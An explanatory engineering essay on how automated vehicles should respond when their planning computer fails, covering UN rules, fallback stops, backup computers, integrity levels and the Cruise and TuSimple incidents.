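In June 2026, a UN forum approved identical rules for automated driving systems under two international agreements. The rules are not yet in force as a UN regulation. According to a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), draft Regulation No. 185 counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object within six months. It would then take effect immediately. A UN official told AFP that he expected this in January 2027, CTV News reported. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

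The new rules use the term *mitigated risk condition*. They cover systems that rely on a person to take over and systems that don't. If a person who is supposed to take over fails to respond, the car must reach this condition by itself, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security.

The *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises proposed guidance. Under that guidance, the rules specify when a car needs to reach a mitigated risk condition, but leave the manufacturer to decide how it gets there and where it ends up. The car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. The guidance's examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

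SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes clarifying that both kinds of system must aim for a safe location when they leave the conditions they were designed for. A platform that can't sense the road can't choose that location itself, so it needs a planner, a backup computer or a path that one of them supplied earlier.

### Detecting a lost planner

The platform has to notice the failure before it can respond, and it can do so with a few simple checks on each message.

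| Check | What the platform compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Time since the last message with a fixed maximum | A faulty planner that keeps sending |
| Message counter | Each message's number with the previous one | A frozen planner whose communication software keeps counting |
| Timestamp | Age of the request with a fixed maximum | Old results with a new timestamp |
| Checksum | A number calculated from the message with the one sent alongside it | A value that was wrong before transmission |
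| Plausibility | The request with limits, earlier requests and the car's motion | A smooth but wrong request |

A timeout that is too short causes needless stops. Suppose the planner sends 100 messages a second and one in 1,000 fails to arrive on time, independently of the others. A platform that reacts to a single missing message would stop the car about every 10 seconds. Waiting for two missing messages in a row would reduce this to about once every 3 hours of driving, and waiting for three to about once every 2,800 hours. False alarms would be more frequent on an overloaded network, which tends to lose several messages together. Waiting for three messages delays the reaction by only 0.03 seconds, during which a car moving at 30 m/s travels 0.9 m.

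The program that computes the motion should increase the counter itself, rather than leave this to the communication software, so that the platform can detect a frozen planner. The platform can also send a changing number that the planner must process and return. Neither method shows that the planned motion is sensible, and the platform will carry out an outdated command that passes every check.

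*A Pragmatic Approach to Safe Operation for Driverless Shuttles During Development*, by Strauß, Pinke and colleagues, describes how Continental's shuttle combines several of these checks. The brake controller examines the timing, checksum and values of the commands it receives and can stop the vehicle by itself. Another controller checks the commands from the planning computer. If it finds an error, it replaces them with a command to brake and steer straight.

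The shuttle also compares the actual steering angle with the requested one, because steering faults leave little time. With a sideways acceleration of 6.5 m/s², the shuttle would be 1.5 m off course in 0.7 seconds, before the onboard safety operator could react. Strauß and colleagues say that even immediate emergency braking couldn't prevent a crash then, so they also limit how fast the steering may turn.

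A monitor can fail for the same reason as the software it checks. The driverless race car Shelley reduces this risk with a monitor that runs on separate hardware and is written in a different programming language, as Taş, Kuhnt and colleagues describe in *Functional System Architectures towards Fully Automated Driving*. When the monitor detects an error state, a value out of range or a logical inconsistency, it stops the car along the path. This works on an empty track, where the car only has to stay within the road boundaries.

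### Blind braking on a bend

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) around a bend of 1,000 m radius when it loses its planner. The bend is so gentle that the sideways acceleration is only 0.9 m/s². If the platform straightens the wheels and brakes with a deceleration a, the car stops after the usual distance d = v²/2a. By then, its distance from the intended path is approximately

y = d² / 2R = v⁴ / (8a²R)

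Braking at 2 m/s², the car stops after 225 m, about 25 m outside its path. At 7.85 m/s², the full grip of the dry road in the earlier examples, it stops after 57 m, still 1.6 m outside its path. The lane in those examples leaves only 0.85 m on each side.

The error grows with the fourth power of speed, so a straight stop can suit slow vehicles. Strauß and colleagues distinguish three emergency stops. Below 15 km/h, the shuttle brakes without steering torque. In cities, at up to 70 km/h, a vehicle should stop in its lane using a predefined steering and braking profile. At higher speeds, it should reach the emergency lane.

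The 15 km/h boundary looks reasonable. If a vehicle steers straight and brakes at 3.5 m/s² on a tight bend of 20 m radius, it stops about 15 cm off its path when it starts at 15 km/h, but more than 2 m off when it starts at 30 km/h. Continental's shuttle responds by braking and steering straight, and because it could reach 30 km/h, this would not keep it in its lane everywhere.

Holding the last steering angle is better on a steady bend, but most cars will then turn more tightly as they slow. They understeer, so they need slightly more steering at high speed than at low speed to follow the same bend. The table uses the wheelbase and understeer constant from the stability-control example.

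| Response at 30 m/s | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 7.85 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Straighten the wheels | 25 m outside the path | 1.6 m outside |
| Hold the steering angle | 5 m inside | 0.3 m inside |
| Hold the angle, but the road straightens after 50 m | 20 m inside | 0.3 m inside |

The platform could instead keep the path's curvature constant, using the measured speed and yaw rate to adjust the steering as the car slows. That removes the error from understeer, but the car still won't follow a road that straightens or bends the other way.

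Hard braking reduces all of these errors but raises the risk of a rear-end collision. Suppose a driver follows 45 m behind at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². The following car stops in time if the driverless car brakes at 2 m/s², but hits it at about 65 km/h if the driverless car brakes at 7.85 m/s².

### Storing a stopping path

The planner can send a complete stopping path with its normal requests. The platform stores the latest one and follows it if the planner fails. Each path has to start with a short stretch of normal driving, because the platform needs time to detect the failure. If the planner renews the path every 0.1 seconds and the platform waits for three missing updates, the car covers 9 m at 30 m/s before the platform switches to the stored path.

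Before accepting a path, the platform can check that it begins near the car's current position and speed, ends with the car stopped, and stays within the limits on braking and sideways acceleration. If a new path fails these checks, the platform keeps the old one. It must start following the old path before the stretch of normal driving runs out. The car then always has a way to stop, as long as the platform works.

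The renewal interval should be short compared with the time in which traffic changes. A car can cut in within a few seconds, so a path that is one second old may already be blocked. But even a path renewed just before the failure gets older while the car follows it. Stopping from 30 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 15 seconds, in which a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers about 22 m. Braking at 4 m/s² halves the stopping time.

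The car can also drift off the stored path, because the platform has to estimate its position from wheel speeds and yaw rate. If the estimated heading is off by half a degree at the start, the car ends up about 2 m off the path after 225 m, or 1 m off after the 112 m it needs to stop at 4 m/s². Both errors are far smaller than 25 m, but still enough to cross a lane marking. A camera that detects lane markings would help if it doesn't depend on the failed computer.

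### Handing over to a second computer

A second computer with its own sensors can respond to traffic during the stop, which a stored path cannot do. Its software can be simpler than the main planner's because it only has to find a way to stop safely, not complete the trip.

Taş and colleagues describe a basic form of this in A1, the car that won a Korean competition for autonomous vehicles in 2012. A management module monitored a signal from each of the other modules and activated a backup when a critical one failed. This prevented some accidents that software errors would have caused. The result is evidence that backups can work, but it comes from a competition and doesn't show how often they would fail in traffic.

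If the main and backup computers run the same program, the same input may crash both. They also need separate power, and the platform needs an unambiguous rule for which computer's requests to follow. Once the platform has switched to the backup, it should not accept the main planner's requests again until the car has stopped, because a planner that repeatedly fails and recovers could make the car alternate between two incompatible paths.

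Continental's generic design includes a second control computer, but Strauß and colleagues left it out of the prototype. They didn't need the shuttle to continue its trip after a failure, so the brake controller stopped it. Omitting the second computer was sensible for a slow vehicle with a safety operator, but would be much harder to justify on a motorway.

### Brakes, steering and power for the last stop

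Toyota's draft specification for its detachable-planner vehicles, from November 2019, has a three-step failure strategy:

1. The vehicle detects the failure and corrects its effects.
2. Following the planner's instructions, it stops in a safe space, normally braking at less than 0.2 g.
3. It secures itself against rolling away.

The platform must keep the necessary functions working for 15 seconds after a single failure. The strategy doesn't cover several failures at once. Any single fault in the brakes must leave at least 0.3 g of braking, and one in the steering must leave the same capability there. The parking brake and the transmission lock back each other up, although either alone holds the car only on a gentler slope. A secondary power supply runs a limited set of systems for a certain time, and critical communication lines are duplicated.

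At 0.2 g, a car can stop within 15 seconds from about 106 km/h. If the planner first spends 5 seconds looking for a gap, the car can stop in the remaining 10 seconds only from about 71 km/h or less. Braking at the full 0.3 g raises that limit back to about 106 km/h. So 15 seconds is enough to stop in the lane at most speeds, but rather short for crossing several lanes to reach the shoulder.

Toyota's strategy only covers faults in the platform, because it relies on the planner's instructions to stop the car. It doesn't specify what the platform should do when the planner is unavailable, and the draft's entry for communication faults reads "T.B.D.". The planner's supplier has to provide a redundant power supply, isolated from the platform's. This makes losing the planner less likely, but its software can still fail.

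Strauß and colleagues at Continental require the backup brakes to reach at least 5 m/s² if normal braking can reach 3.5 m/s², because the shuttle keeps moving while the controllers detect the fault. At 30 km/h, a stop at 3.5 m/s² takes 9.9 m. If the main brakes fail at the start of that stop and the backup takes over 0.3 seconds later, the shuttle has 7.4 m left and must brake at 4.7 m/s² to stop in that distance.

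A car with only 0.3 g of braking left after a brake fault needs 33 m to stop from 50 km/h, compared with 12 m with full dry grip. That much braking is enough for an orderly stop, but not if the fault occurs just as someone steps into the road.

The backup also needs regular self-tests, because a fault could otherwise go unnoticed for months until the car needs it. It still needs anti-lock braking, because hard braking could make the vehicle unstable. Strauß and colleagues don't rely on the electric motors for the final stop, because a fault in the motors' control loop could make the shuttle speed up or reverse.

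The shuttle has two 48-volt supplies. If one fails, the shuttle stops with moderate braking instead of making an emergency stop, which is safer for standing passengers. Strauß and colleagues report that the prototype was released and operated successfully, but they give no failure rates, so the paper is better evidence that the design is workable than that it is reliable.

### When standstill is dangerous

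Stopping on a level crossing can be worse than driving on. If a car's planner fails at 50 km/h, 40 m before the tracks, braking at 2 m/s² takes 48 m and leaves the car on them. Braking at 7.85 m/s² stops it well before them. A train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs almost 400 m to stop. The platform has no information about where the tracks are, but the planner can choose stored paths that end before or beyond them.

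A tunnel may have no shoulder, and if there is a fire, passengers need to get out quickly. A car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is in the path of drivers who don't expect it, and its passengers can't safely leave. Hazard lights help, but a driver coming round a bend may see them too late.

In 2025, the driverless-taxi company Zoox recalled 258 vehicles because their software could make them brake hard unexpectedly. NHTSA had opened an investigation after motorcyclists ran into the back of two Zoox test vehicles. A fallback that brakes just as hard would create the same danger, although these incidents were not planner failures in the sense used here.

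Many cars may also stop at once. One stopped car is usually just a nuisance, but dozens can block ambulances and fire engines. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. Waymo said its cars could handle dark traffic lights but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and that a surge of requests caused delays.

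Regulators may not learn about every stop in an unsafe place. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal on the UN rules, points out that the text on failures to reach a mitigated risk condition doesn't require a report when a car reaches the condition in an unsafe place. The rules also don't define an unsafe place. A manufacturer could therefore have a good record of reaching the condition even if its cars regularly stop in unsafe places.

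### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes. Exponent found that the taxi's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was supposed to pull over rather than stay where it was. The software also failed to recognise that the pedestrian was under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

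California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision.

Pulling over is usually a good way to reach a minimal risk condition, because it gets the car out of traffic. In this case, the manoeuvre caused further injury, and staying stopped in the lane would have been safer. The brakes and steering worked, and the speed was within any reasonable limit on motion.

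A platform could follow a simple rule and refuse to move again after any collision it detects. This would have prevented the dragging if the platform had detected the impact. Toyota's 2019 draft has crash signals for airbag deployment and for shutting off the high-voltage circuit, but a slow collision with a pedestrian might trigger neither. The rule would also keep a car stopped on a level crossing after a minor bump.

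The EU rules let a person help with this decision. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, an on-board operator can ask the stationary vehicle to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. A remote operator can do the same if it is safe. At 6 km/h, clearing a 15 m crossing takes 9 seconds, plus the time the operator needs to understand the situation. The operator also needs a way to tell whether someone is under the car, because cameras mounted for driving may not show this.

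## How far the limits bound the harm from a faulty planner

Strict limits on motion wouldn't have stopped the Cruise taxi from dragging the pedestrian. Makers who offer a self-limiting vehicle platform as protection against a faulty planner therefore have to show which harms it limits. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Every command that moves the car reaches the actuators through the platform's limits.
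2. The limits hold whatever the planner requests.
3. Motion within the limits does bounded harm.
4. The platform works correctly and doesn't fail together with the planner.

If all four premises were true, the harm would be bounded whatever errors the planner contained. Nobody would have to verify the planner, which is very hard when the planner is learned. Careful engineering can make the premises about routing and the limits nearly true. The premise about harm is false for requests that are smooth but wrong, and the premise about the platform depends on details such as which fuse supplies which computer.

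### Ways around the limits

Most cars connect their electronic control units with a CAN bus, a shared cable on which messages are labeled by content but usually carry no proof of who sent them. If the planner's computer is on the same bus as the steering controller, it can send steering commands that the platform hasn't checked, and the controller can't tell them from checked ones.

Designers also have to look for less obvious routes:

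- Workshops use diagnostic messages to run the brake pump or open individual valves. A controller should accept these only at a standstill, so the protection depends on its speed reading.
- Parking assistance needs a lot of steering torque, because the tyres of a nearly stationary car resist turning. A device that reports 8 km/h to the steering controller while the car is doing 110 km/h makes that torque available on a motorway.
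- Someone who wants more torque than the manufacturer allows can change the limits in the steering controller's firmware. The manufacturer's tests then no longer cover the software in the car.
- Emergency braking, a remote operator's console and a backup computer may each have a separate connection to the actuators, with different limits or none.

Software that has no code for diagnostic commands is very unlikely to produce a valid one by accident, so most planner faults will arrive as ordinary motion requests. This makes the premise much easier to satisfy for accidents than for deliberate intrusion. But some of these routes are in normal use, and developers may leave a test connection enabled for convenience.

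Makers can close most of the routes around the limits by giving the planner's computer a single connection, to a gateway that passes on only checked motion requests. They can also put the final limit in the controller that drives the steering motor, where few commands can get around it. But the same motor may also assist a human driver, who sometimes needs to steer harder than the planner's limits permit, so the controller needs a reliable way to detect whether the driver or the planner is steering. Engineers can test the result by sending forbidden commands from every connection the planner's computer has and checking whether the wheels move.

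### What a proof about the limits covers

Saturation takes two lines of code. One replaces any number above the upper limit with the upper limit, and the other replaces any number below the lower limit with the lower limit. The result is therefore within the limits for any number requested, which can be proved without knowing anything about the planner.

On a real computer, a request can also be "not a number", a special floating-point value that results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false, so neither line of code applies and the invalid value passes through to the actuator. This is easy to fix by using whole numbers, or by accepting a request only if the program can confirm that it lies between the limits. But a proof on paper would have missed the problem, so the proof has to be about the program that runs in the car.

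Engineers can test a small enough program on every possible input. Suppose a rate limiter takes a 16-bit request and a 16-bit previous command, which gives 2³² combinations, or about 4.3 billion. A computer that checks 10 million a second finishes in about seven minutes. If the limit also depends on a 16-bit speed reading, there are 2⁴⁸ combinations and the same test takes almost 11 months, so a mathematical proof becomes more practical. Manufacturers may use neither exhaustive testing nor proof. According to *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020), ISO 26262 doesn't strictly require formal verification and focuses on failure analysis, testing and validation.

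All of this concerns the command. What the car does also depends on sensors, above all on the speed reading. Toyota's steering-rate limit depends on it, as the patent application *Vehicle, Method of Controlling Vehicle, and Vehicle Control Interface Box* confirms, and so does any limit on sideways acceleration. If the platform calculates the permitted steering angle from a measured speed v_m while the car actually travels at v, the sideways acceleration can reach

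a_y = a_max × (v / v_m)²

With a_max = 2.94 m/s², the platform permits 3.06 m/s² if the speed reading is 2% too low, which hardly matters, and 3.6 m/s² if it is 10% too low. If a faulty sensor reports 50 km/h at 100 km/h, the platform permits 11.8 m/s². This is more than dry tyres can supply, so the car slides even though the program behaves exactly as proved.

Small errors of this kind are normal. The platform usually calculates speed from the wheels' diameter and how fast they turn. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that the estimate of the diameter is quite uncertain just after the vehicle starts and improves as it drives. The guarantee therefore has to be conditional. If the speed reading is within 2% and the tyres have enough grip, the sideways acceleration stays below 3.06 m/s².

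### Who uses the extra 0.7 seconds?

The usual argument that limited motion is harmless comes from driver assistance, where a driver can correct a gentle error. Werling and colleagues, who describe the safety framework behind BMW's first level 3 system, point out that the limits also make testing practical. If a limiter prevents steering torque too strong for the driver to resist, engineers can accept perhaps one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, and they can demonstrate this rate with field tests.

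In the earlier lane example, caps of 2.94 m/s² on sideways acceleration and 2.94 m/s³ on sideways jerk delayed the car's arrival at the lane marking by about 0.7 seconds. But a driver or monitor has to react well before then, because the car keeps moving sideways after the correction starts. The table shows how much time they have to react when a fault makes the planner request full steering on a dry road. It assumes a slightly wider car, with 0.8 m to spare on each side, and steering that responds immediately.

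| | No caps | Both caps at 2.94 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the lane marking | 0.45 s | 1.18 s |
| Sideways speed at the marking | 3.5 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| Sideways speed 2 m beyond the marking | 6.6 m/s | 4.0 m/s |
| Latest start of a correction that must obey the caps | – | 0.52 s |
| Latest start of a correction that may use full dry grip | 0.32 s | 1.08 s |

The platform's limits don't apply to the driver's own steering, so an attentive driver who countersteers hard has a little over a second, which is just about enough. This is a good reason for caps of roughly this size in a system such as openpilot. *Safety*, part of openpilot's documentation, also states that driver alertness is necessary but not sufficient.

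Without a driver, the time is useful only if a second computer, the monitor, detects the fault. If the monitor's correction has to pass through the same caps, it has 0.52 seconds, less than half as long as it would have if it could use the tyres' full grip. Exempting the monitor from the caps gives it that longer time, but an error in the monitor can then accelerate the car sideways at 7.85 m/s². A reasonable compromise would let the monitor exceed the caps only to reduce the car's sideways speed, which the platform can estimate from its own sensors.

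Without a monitor, the capped car crosses the marking at a lower sideways speed than the uncapped car but keeps accelerating. Two metres further out, it is moving sideways faster than the uncapped car was at the marking. A cap on acceleration doesn't cap speed or distance, so after a few seconds it may change only where the car crashes. Werling and colleagues similarly conclude that, in their field, leaving extreme faults to the limiter and moderate ones to the driver doesn't work from level 3 upwards, because the driver is no longer a dependable fallback.

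### The pedestrian the planner doesn't see

A car is travelling at a constant 50 km/h on a straight, dry street. A pedestrian is standing in its lane 40 m ahead, but the perception software fails to detect them, and the planner requests zero acceleration and zero steering. Full braking would stop the car in about 12 m. Instead, the car reaches the pedestrian after 2.9 seconds, still at 50 km/h, a speed that can easily kill.

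This planner breaks no limit, because its sideways acceleration, jerk, braking and steering rate are all zero. Tightening the limits therefore can't help, even to the point where the car can barely turn. Motion within the limits can still kill someone, so they don't bound the harm in the sense that matters here.

Better perception can make such cases rarer, but Werling and colleagues use almost this example, a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 m, to argue that current perception systems can't meet it with certainty. Intensive testing will always turn up violations, and new combinations of light, weather and clothing can produce more. Even if perception became good enough that the platform could ignore such cases, that would depend on the planner, and the argument for the platform was supposed to hold for any planner.

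A cap on speed does reduce the harm. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so it has 64% less at 30 km/h than at 50 km/h, and 84% less at 20 km/h. Lower speed also gives a pedestrian more time to move away. For a slow shuttle, the cap gives substantial protection without needing any information about obstacles. It is much less useful for a car that has to keep up with traffic at 50 km/h, since the platform can't distinguish a city street from an empty ring road and so can't lower the cap on the street.

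A cap on braking can increase the harm here, as in the earlier emergency example. If the perception software detects the pedestrian at 15 m, full braking stops the car almost 3 m short of the pedestrian, but with braking capped at 3.5 m/s², the car hits the pedestrian at 34 km/h.

The same test applies to the other kinds of planner fault. The table lists a frozen planner separately because the platform's timeouts can't detect the fault when the timestamps are fresh.

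| Planner fault | Example | Effect of the platform | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible request | 5 degrees of steering at 100 km/h | Usually prevents the skid, if the friction estimate is right | The car doesn't follow the planned path and may leave its lane |
| Possible but violent request | Full swerve on an empty road | Softened | The car still leaves its lane unless something corrects it in time |
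| Smooth but wrong request | Constant 50 km/h towards an unseen pedestrian | Untouched, except by a cap on speed | All of it |
| Missing or outdated request | The planner's computer crashes in a bend | Prevents the car from driving on without control | The car may stop in a dangerous place |
| Frozen planner that keeps sending | An old, gentle steering angle with new timestamps | Untouched | As for a smooth but wrong request |

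Even a gentle steering fault can cause a serious crash. A sideways acceleration of 0.3 m/s², about a tenth of the cap, takes the car over the lane marking in 2.3 seconds. On a two-lane road, this can lead to a head-on collision, and a passenger might not notice anything unusual beforehand.

A platform with suitable limits can bound the harm a faulty planner causes through skids, rollovers and throwing passengers around inside the car. It can bound the harm from hitting someone only by limiting the car's speed.

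### Integrity levels

The hazard ratings of ISO 26262 determine how much care the platform's limits need. Severity runs from S1 to S3, exposure (how common the relevant driving situation is) from E1 to E4, and controllability from C1 (easily controlled) to C3. If no rating is zero, the standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A sum of 7 gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Any lower sum gives QM (quality management).

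A sudden full swerve on a motorway scores 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, a total of 10, which is level D. If limits make the swerve gentle enough for a driver to correct easily, controllability falls to C1 and the total to 8, which is level B. Werling and colleagues say that moderate lane-keeping faults usually end up at QM, but that also requires lower severity or exposure. Without a driver, controllability returns to C3 and the level to D. The standard also allows for the reactions of other road users, but it would be optimistic to rely on a driver in the next lane to avoid the swerving vehicle.

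These levels describe how rigorously software is developed rather than how often it fails. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, does link its highest level to between one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion hours. But Werling and colleagues note that there is no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically. The standards therefore prescribe development methods, such as more rigorous reviews and tests at higher levels. The care required at level D is good evidence that a limiter is correct, but not proof.

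*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that each lower-level requirement takes the highest level among the requirements it comes from. A speed sensor whose reading sets a level D steering limit would therefore have to meet level D, which is expensive.

Makers can reduce the cost by splitting a requirement between two parts, which the standard calls decomposition. A level D requirement can be split into two level B requirements, one C and one A, or one D and one QM (ordinary quality management). The last option is attractive for a self-limiting platform because the limiter takes the level D requirement and the complicated planner needs only QM. The standard requires the parts to be sufficiently independent and each part to be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself.

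Whether a limiter can relieve the planner of a safety requirement depends on how the makers word it. The limiter alone can ensure that "sideways acceleration shall not exceed 2.94 m/s²", so the planner can be QM for that requirement. But a limiter without outward-facing sensors can't ensure that "the car shall not hit pedestrians", so makers can't split that requirement between the limiter and the planner, and the full level stays with the planner and its perception software. A level D limiter therefore doesn't justify developing the planner to a lower standard for duties the limiter can't perform.

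Even redundant parts may not meet this condition. In Werling and colleagues' example architecture, camera, radar and lidar channels vote on emergency braking, but none is reliable enough to meet the requirement alone. By their reading of ISO 26262, each channel keeps the original safety integrity level. They regard this as a limitation of the standard, since the redundancy stops an error in one channel from affecting the car.

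*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that the standard tacitly assumes a function is safe once it detects a fault and switches off. This assumption doesn't hold for a limiter on a driverless car, because if the limiter switches off, the car either loses its steering or steers without limits.

### Common causes

The probabilities of separate failures can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. Werling and colleagues illustrate the gain from independence with three sensors that miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, in a car that brakes if at least two sensors detect a pedestrian. After allowing for the small sample, they estimate the sensors' failure probabilities at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the failures are independent, at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian about once in 91,000 encounters.

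A common cause, such as a voltage drop that disables all three sensors in one of every 10,000 encounters, would make the combined failure rate ten times as high, about 1 in 9,000. Improving the individual sensors could then prevent only about a tenth of the failures, because the common cause accounts for the rest.

The planner and the platform can share several such causes:

- *Power.* A voltage drop may make the planner's computer send nonsense and restart the limiter at the same moment. A limiter that has just restarted doesn't know the previous command, which it needs for a rate limit.
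- *Speed.* If both use the same wrong speed reading, the planner underestimates how hard it is cornering, and the platform agrees with it.
- *Vehicle data.* A wrong wheelbase in a shared configuration file produces the same error in the planner's path and the platform's check.
- *People.* If the same team misunderstands a sign convention, both programs may treat left as right.

Sharing one speed signal between the planner and the platform is probably the most tempting shortcut, since every car already has one and duplicating it costs money. If the signal reads 50 km/h when the car is travelling at 100 km/h, even a planner with no fault could request a bend that it calculates needs 2.9 m/s² of lateral acceleration, and the platform would accept the request, although the bend actually needs four times as much. A separate accelerometer would reveal the error if the platform compared the measured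 acceleration with the calculated value.

The platform doesn't always have to be completely separate from the planner. In a Simplex architecture, a simple, verified safety layer guards against faults in a more complicated function. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proves that the safety layer can also use information from the machine-learning software without losing the original guarantee, if that information comes from a function independent of the one being guarded. By the same reasoning, a platform could use the planner's camera to recognise snow and lower the platform's limits, as long as the fault it is guarding against can't also corrupt the snow detection. That would be hard to establish if the planner and the snow detection ran on the same processor.

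The proof assumes that the safety layer never produces a fault within its verified domain, and it excludes failures in subsystems that the layer neither monitors nor controls, such as lane detection. This kind of guarantee is still useful, but the maker has to justify the assumption with evidence about the actual hardware.

### A platform that brakes by itself

Stability control, which is part of the vehicle platform, has itself caused unwanted braking. In March 2013, Honda recalled Pilot, Acura MDX and Acura RL vehicles from the 2005 and 2006 model years in the United States. The recall, NHTSA campaign 13V-092, potentially affected 183,576 vehicles (NHTSA, 2013).

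American Honda (2013) explained that manufacturing damage to a capacitor in the stability-control unit could make the system brake lightly for a fraction of a second without input from the driver. If the driver was already braking, the car could brake harder than the driver intended. On some of the Pilots, a loose electrical ground bolt might have a similar effect. Acura's *Safety Recall* (2013), a bulletin for dealers, states that the damaged part causes the system to misinterpret a signal.

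No limit on the planner's requests would have prevented this, because the unwanted braking started in the unit that controls the brakes. Honda knew of no crashes or injuries, and the case doesn't outweigh the evidence that stability control saves lives. But it shows that a fault as ordinary as a loose bolt can break the assumption that the platform works correctly, even in mass-produced cars from an experienced manufacturer.

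Honda learned of the problem partly through drivers' complaints. Passengers in a driverless car may not notice a fraction of a second of light braking, or may take it for the planner's decision. According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, automation removes the human who usually handles unanticipated failures once they occur. A driverless platform therefore has to compare the measured deceleration with the applied request and record the difference. The planner's maker should also have access to those records, because an owner who sees the car brake for no reason will probably blame the planner.

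### The TuSimple crash

On 6 April 2022, a truck with TuSimple's self-driving system was travelling at 65 mph (105 km/h) on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, when it suddenly veered left. It crossed another lane and the shoulder and hit a concrete barrier. A safety driver and an engineer were on board, and nobody was injured.

*The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022), by Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, reproduces TuSimple's report to NHTSA. In it, TuSimple blamed human error. The two people in the cab had tried to switch on the driving system when its computer was not initialised. According to the company, the "uninitialized vehicle control unit rotated the steering to the left". The safety driver took over too late to avoid the barrier.

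The Wall Street Journal saw an internal TuSimple report, according to which the truck carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old and that the system should have erased (*Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple*, 2022). FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash* gives a similar account. This is consistent with TuSimple's explanation to NHTSA, because a computer that nobody has reset may still hold its last command. An outdated command very probably turned the wheels, although the company's public report doesn't mention one.

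The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking in the US, investigated. TuSimple (2023) announced that the agency had closed the case without penalties and that NHTSA had not opened one. The announcement gives no technical cause.

A limit on the age of commands would have stopped the turn, because the command was two and a half minutes old and any sensible timeout is thousands of times shorter. At a steady 65 mph, the truck would have covered more than 4 km since the planner issued the command. The Carnegie Mellon researchers interviewed by The Wall Street Journal said that the truck shouldn't respond to commands even a few hundredths of a second old.

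A check before engagement would also have worked. The researchers said a safety driver should never be able to switch on a system that isn't working properly, and TuSimple added such a check after the crash. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022) quotes the company as saying it first grounded its entire autonomous fleet. Unlike this check, an age limit would also catch a command that becomes outdated during the drive.

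The third safeguard limited how sharply the truck could turn at 65 mph. A lateral acceleration cap of 2.94 m/s² would have held it to a radius of at least 287 m, or about 1.2 degrees of steering if the tractor's wheelbase is 6 m. That could prevent a rollover, which is a greater danger for a truck than for a car. With wheels 1.9 m apart and a centre of gravity 2 m up, the inner wheels lift at a lateral acceleration of about 4.7 m/s², well below what dry tyres can supply.

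But the cap wouldn't have kept the truck in its lane. A truck 2.6 m wide has about half a metre to spare on each side of a US motorway lane. With the same cap on jerk as before, it would have crossed the marking after about one second. The safety driver would have had somewhat longer to countersteer, if they could override the steering. The Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that TuSimple's safety drivers had complained that turning the wheel didn't always switch the system off, and that managers had dismissed their concerns. A company spokesman said TuSimple actively reviews employees' concerns.

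All three safeguards also need a working computer to run on. In TuSimple's account, the uninitialised part was the vehicle control unit, which turned the steering. If the checks had been in that unit, they might not have run either. The steering controller itself would then have had to reject the command, using its own clock to judge the command's age and its own speed reading to limit the turn.

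## Giving the platform some knowledge of obstacles

The platform can catch a smooth but wrong request, such as driving on towards a pedestrian the planner has missed, only if it has information that something is in the way. How much more information it needs depends on where the planner went wrong.

Sometimes the perception software detects a pedestrian, but the planner wrongly predicts that they will stay out of the car's path. A lower layer can then use the same list of detected objects and reach a better decision with simpler rules. If the pedestrian is missing from the list, only a layer with its own detection software, and preferably its own sensor, can catch the fault.

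The table lists four designs in order of how much they have to know.

| Design | What it has to know | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Distance and closing speed of whatever is in the car's path | Brakes late and hard |
| Distance rule | The same, plus how hard both vehicles can brake | Brakes as soon as the gap is too small |
| Simple second controller | Also the road ahead and the condition of the planner | Takes over and brings the car to a safe state |
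| Fail-safe trajectories | Every place that other road users could legally reach | Releases a plan only if a verified stop can follow it |

### An emergency brake that can overrule the planner

Many ordinary cars already have automatic emergency braking. A simple version calculates how hard the car would have to brake. For a stationary object at a distance d, the required deceleration is

a = v² / 2d

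At 50 km/h, the deceleration needed to stop before reaching the pedestrian is 2.4 m/s² from 40 m away and 6 m/s² from 16 m. If the emergency brake triggers when the needed deceleration reaches 6 m/s², the car travels 2 m before the brakes respond and another 12 m before stopping on a dry road, almost 2 m short of the pedestrian. The planner doesn't have to do anything, because the platform follows whichever request is for harder braking, as Toyota's does with its pre-collision system.

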